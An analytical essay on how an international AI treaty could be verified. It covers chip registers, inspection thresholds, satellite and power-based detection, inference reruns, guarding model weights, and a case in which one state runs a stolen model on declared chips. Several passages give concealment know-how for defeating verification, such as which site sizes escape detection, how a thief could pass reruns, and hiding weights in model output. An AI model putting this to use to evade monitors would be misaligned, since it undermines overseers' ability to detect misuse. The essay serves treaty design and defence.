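Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, three firms make the fast memory the chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors. Inspectors at a few dozen factories could therefore see nearly every new chip.

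*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full draft of MIRI's model treaty, which would use this bottleneck. Inspectors would follow each chip from manufacture to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Each country would submit a register of its chip clusters, with serial numbers where possible, and update it at least every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until they were destroyed under supervision.

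Such a register would be close to material accountancy and in some ways better, because chips can be counted one by one, while some nuclear material sticks to pipes and the amount in a tank has to be estimated. But the register would have to begin with the chips that already exist, and no one has a full list of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. That leaves 22 per cent untraced, compared with an expected measurement error of about 1 per cent at a plutonium plant. The comparison is a little unfair, since Epoch AI worked from public information and inspectors would have sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten think better tracing would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Even 1 per cent of those could run 100,000 copies of the hypothetical model.

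Scher and Thiergart still think it is better to track chips than to search for secret data centres. They expect that a state could probably hide a group of 5,000 chips it already had, so inspectors have the best chance of catching the state while it is trying to get them. More than 80 per cent of data centres' electricity goes to work other than AI, so inspectors who started by looking for data centres would spend most of their time at the wrong ones.

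The burden of inspections looks bearable. Owners would have to reveal where their chips are, but Baker points out that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy plants, and that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. He roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting large-scale AI development would be no higher than what states already accept for nuclear inspections. China's growing chip industry is a harder problem, because inspectors would have to work in Chinese factories too.

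A good chip register would make it difficult for a thief to build up a secret fleet from new chips, but it would help little against a thief that already had enough chips.

### Inspecting smaller sites

Every proposal leaves some sites too small to inspect, and a stolen model can run on very few chips. The obvious response is to lower the size threshold for inspection. MIRI's draft would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten compare it with seven other proposals, only three of which set numerical limits. *Keep the Future Human* would begin regulating sites at 10¹⁸ calculations a second, or about 1,000 H100s, and another proposal would begin at a tenth of that.

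Under MIRI's draft, a cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory on its chips would also need monitoring, even if it were slow. Scher and colleagues included this rule to prevent countries from spreading a training run over many small sites, but it would also restrict which stolen models a thief could run without inspection. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, which would not fit in an exempt cluster's chip memory. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would fit if each weight took up half a byte.

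A low threshold is only useful if inspectors can find the sites above it. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that satellite images make undeclared data centres easy to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed the evidence and found that this is true of large ones. One researcher trained a program to recognise data centres from above. It identified every one in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones.

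Large computing sites are easier to spot than small ones, mainly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips needs the kind of equipment found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. Electricity records don't help much either, since a site that size uses about as much power as a medium-sized business.

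Those results are for data centres that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice if a government were actively concealing it, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They also say that the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find sites of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about sites of 1,000, and think anything below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

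Some exotic hiding places for a data center seem unlikely. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers whether a state could train a frontier model on the seabed using the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. Power and cooling would be manageable, but large training runs need frequent repairs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run was interrupted about every three hours. Ships laying cables and lowering capsules would also be easy to see. The study concludes that a cheating state would be more likely to build underground or inside an ordinary industrial building. Someone who stole a finished model would not have to train it, and could run it on equipment that fits in a spare room.

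Smaller thresholds also mean many more inspections. The IAEA monitors a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres large enough to hold 100 H100s, although most would contain few AI chips or none. MIRI proposes moving small clusters into bigger monitored buildings, where their owners would use them remotely. This would make it practical to inspect honest owners, who already rent computing in much the same way, but it would not find dishonest ones. A threshold of 16 chips looks very hard to enforce against a government that is helping to hide the chips.

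### Checking what the chips are doing

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and four co-authors describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, which they call layers. Three monitor hardware. Security features inside a chip could record its work, devices on the cables could copy the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. A complete version of any layer should be able to verify compliance by itself, so a cheat would have to get past all six.

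None of the hardware layers is ready. The chip features would reveal the most, but they require both sides to trust the chip's manufacturer. The devices and sensors could be added to existing chips, though analysing the results securely would probably require separate trusted computers. The scheme covers only large-scale computing, so it would miss a thief running a stolen model for a small team.

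Measurements of electric current would help an inspector look for a forbidden training run. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports that a program using such measurements distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for model families that were new to it.

Inspectors could find out which model is running by repeating some of the work and comparing the outputs. This used to be unreliable because chips round numbers slightly differently, so two runs of the same model might not match. Cankaya (2026) showed in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that an auditor with the right information can reproduce a model's output exactly, even on a different type of Nvidia chip.

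The auditor also needs to know that the operator has not left anything out. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose devices that record a short digital fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data centre. The fingerprints do not reveal the contents, but the auditor can later pick one and ask for the data behind it, and the operator can't substitute other data. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

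Auditors could repeat a random sample of the work rather than all of it. If a share *p* of the work breaks the rules, the chance that *n* random checks all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If all *n* checks are clean, the auditor can be 95 per cent sure that *p* is below about 3/*n*. Three hundred clean checks would therefore put the upper limit on undetected cheating at about 1 per cent. In the earlier example's fleet of 23,000 chips, that is still 230 chips, enough for more than 2,000 copies of the hypothetical model. Ten thousand clean checks would lower the limit to about seven chips.

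With more checks, foreign auditors see more of what a country's companies and citizens ask their models. Governments have rarely agreed to anything that intrusive. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The highest scores went mostly to treaties between Washington and Moscow, led by START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, with about 59. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has many members and no inspectors, scored about 19. Wan and colleagues think deep access will be harder to carry out and justify for AI. Their results suggest that, if it happens, it will most likely be in a deal between the United States and China.

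### Holding weights in a few guarded places

To monitor how people use a model, inspectors need to know where every copy is, so Scher and Thiergart want to confine the weights to a few closely watched data centres. They list strong security for weights among the measures governments must begin early, because it "may be the only chance to monitor inference".

If a government discovers that some chips are missing from its register, it can look for them and add them later, but it can't do the same for a copied file.

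The sites would have to guard against the owner's disloyal staff as well as foreign hackers, and the other parties would need some proof that they did. Rerunning a model to check its answers could also help. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes how to check whether text leaving a site is what the declared model would have produced. Answers with pieces of the weights hidden in them might not match the model's real output.

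The commercial cost would be high for popular models, because companies run them in many data centres. Governments could compromise by applying the rule only to models that could do serious damage in the wrong hands, but they would have to agree on which models those are.

### Informers and intelligence agencies

Human sources have exposed some of the worst violations of past treaties. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how an Iranian opposition group revealed the country's secret nuclear program in 2002. Defectors exposed the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons program, which the Biological Weapons Convention had no means of detecting.

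An AI treaty could encourage insiders to report violations by offering whistleblowers asylum and letting inspectors interview researchers in a neutral country. These measures need no new technology, and a whistleblower could report a stolen model as easily as a hidden training run. Scher and Thiergart point out that the measures could also help verify vague promises that no sensor could check.

Insiders are more likely to expose a secret program when more people know about it. An enrichment program employs thousands of people, but a small unit running a stolen model on a few servers might need only a few dozen, all chosen for their loyalty. Intelligence agencies could look for the effects of the model's use instead, but two of a government's most likely uses for a stolen model are AI research and cyber operations, which Scher and Thiergart think may be hard to spot.

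Inspectors also need to be able to act on a tip. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of another member, which may not refuse. MIRI's draft allows similar inspections but requires an executive council to approve them. The council would start with only the United States and China and decide by consensus. As written, that seems to let either country block an inspection of itself.

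### A stolen model on declared chips

Suppose two countries, A and B, have agreed to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. B has declared 23,000 chips, which run ordinary chatbots for its citizens. B then steals A's best model, which A trained before the treaty, and gives 1,000 of the declared chips to its intelligence service to run the stolen model.

The inspectors count the chips and find all 23,000 where they should be. Satellites show a building that is already known. The current sensors correctly indicate inference, and B's training records are accurate. Some proposals would slow the connections between groups of chips so that they could answer questions but not train a large model together. The stolen model would run normally under that restriction, which is designed to allow inference.

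B might run into limits on training if it tried to improve the model. MIRI's draft treats any further training of an older model as a training run, with monitoring above 10²² FLOP and a ban above 10²³. For a model the size of Kimi K3, B could train on about 16 billion tokens before monitoring began and 160 billion before reaching the ban. That is far too little to build a successor from scratch, but probably plenty to remove the original owner's safeguards and adapt the model to military work.

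Random reruns are much more likely to detect the theft, provided the treaty requires B to declare which model each chip is running. The stolen model accounts for a little over 4 per cent of the work. If B declares that all its chips run the chatbots, 100 random checks would have about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one answer that the chatbots did not produce.

B could avoid that mismatch by declaring the stolen model as its own. The reruns would then match, and the auditor would have to ask where the model came from. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes a check of this kind, which requires a developer to show that it produced a model the way it says it did. B would have no training run to show. It could claim that it trained the model before the treaty and kept no records, so it would help if the parties registered their existing models when they signed. IAEA inspectors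 faced a similar problem in South Africa, where they had to reconstruct years of past uranium production from incomplete records.

People might also expose B. The data centre's staff would know that an intelligence service had taken over some of their machines, even if they did not know why.

Of the checks, only the reruns and the training history are well suited to this case, and a treaty that just limited training would not need either. If B put the model on a few undeclared servers instead, neither check would help, and A would have to rely on intelligence gathering and luck to find it.

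### Limits on training, use and possession

Even if A could prove all this, B would not have broken the treaty, because B agreed not to train a model above the limit and hasn't trained one. A could accuse B of espionage, but governments have long spied on each other and seldom abandon an arms agreement over it.

A treaty could go further and limit use, either by allowing only registered models to run on large clusters or by capping the total computing power at any one site, as *Keep the Future Human* proposes for both training and inference. B's intelligence service would then be in breach, and inspectors would have some way to detect it. This would require permanent monitoring of ordinary commercial activity. Scher and colleagues say that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing something dangerous, and that the second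 task might become impossible as models improve.

A ban on possession would be the closest match to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids most of its members to have nuclear weapons. It would also be the hardest to check, because a model that nobody is running uses no electricity and fits on a portable drive. Switzerland lost track of a set of bomb plans in its own prosecutors' archive, and a country that wanted to keep a file would take much more care to hide it. Governments would be unwise to depend on a ban, but it could still be worth having because it would make a discovered copy a clear violation and legally require officials to report it.

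In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues largely accept these limits. They concede that it is not feasible to stop people from using powerful models that developers have already published, and aim instead to prevent anyone from improving them very much. Their plan, like Barnett's proposal, relies on stopping before anyone trains a model that is catastrophically dangerous to run, so that a thief can steal only models whose risks the world has already accepted. For cyber attacks at least, it may be too late to rely on limiting training alone, because models can already break into a well-protected test network for the price of a cheap flight.

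### A duty to guard weights

A treaty could require every party to prevent thefts, because they are so hard to deal with afterwards. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that stolen weights would help dangerous AI spread much more easily and would complicate international coordination.

Nuclear law has a precedent in the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, in force since 1987. It requires its members to protect nuclear material during international transport, make stealing it a crime, and inform other states concerned if any is stolen. An amendment that took effect in 2016 also requires members to protect material at civilian plants and stores within their own countries. The convention does not provide for inspections to check compliance, and it does not cover material in military programs.

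An equivalent agreement for AI could set a minimum security level for the most capable models and require governments to tell the other parties about any theft. Reporting stolen weights would not help recover them, as reporting stolen plutonium does, but it would warn other governments that a rival's chips might now be running a much more powerful model than they had assumed.

The nuclear convention is aimed mainly at criminals and terrorists, whom all its members want to stop, but in an AI treaty the most dangerous thief might be another signatory. A duty to protect models would be useful even though country A already has good reason to protect its own from country B, because a common standard would stop careful developers from losing ground to careless ones. Third countries would also benefit, since a model stolen from A could be used against them.

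The security standard would have to start below what is needed, because no developer can yet keep out the most capable states. A treaty signed next year could require steady progress towards keeping them out, but it could not realistically require developers to be able to do so already.

Strong security may also make verification harder. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks whether some forms of it could do harm by reducing what other countries can see. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects rivals to deter each other by spying on dangerous AI projects and sabotaging them if necessary, which requires those projects to remain fairly easy to spy on. Counting chips should not conflict much with security, because inspectors can do it without seeing the files on the servers. Rerunning a model's answers conflicts more, because the auditors' computers need a copy of the weights, and each extra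 machine with a copy gives thieves another place to steal them from.
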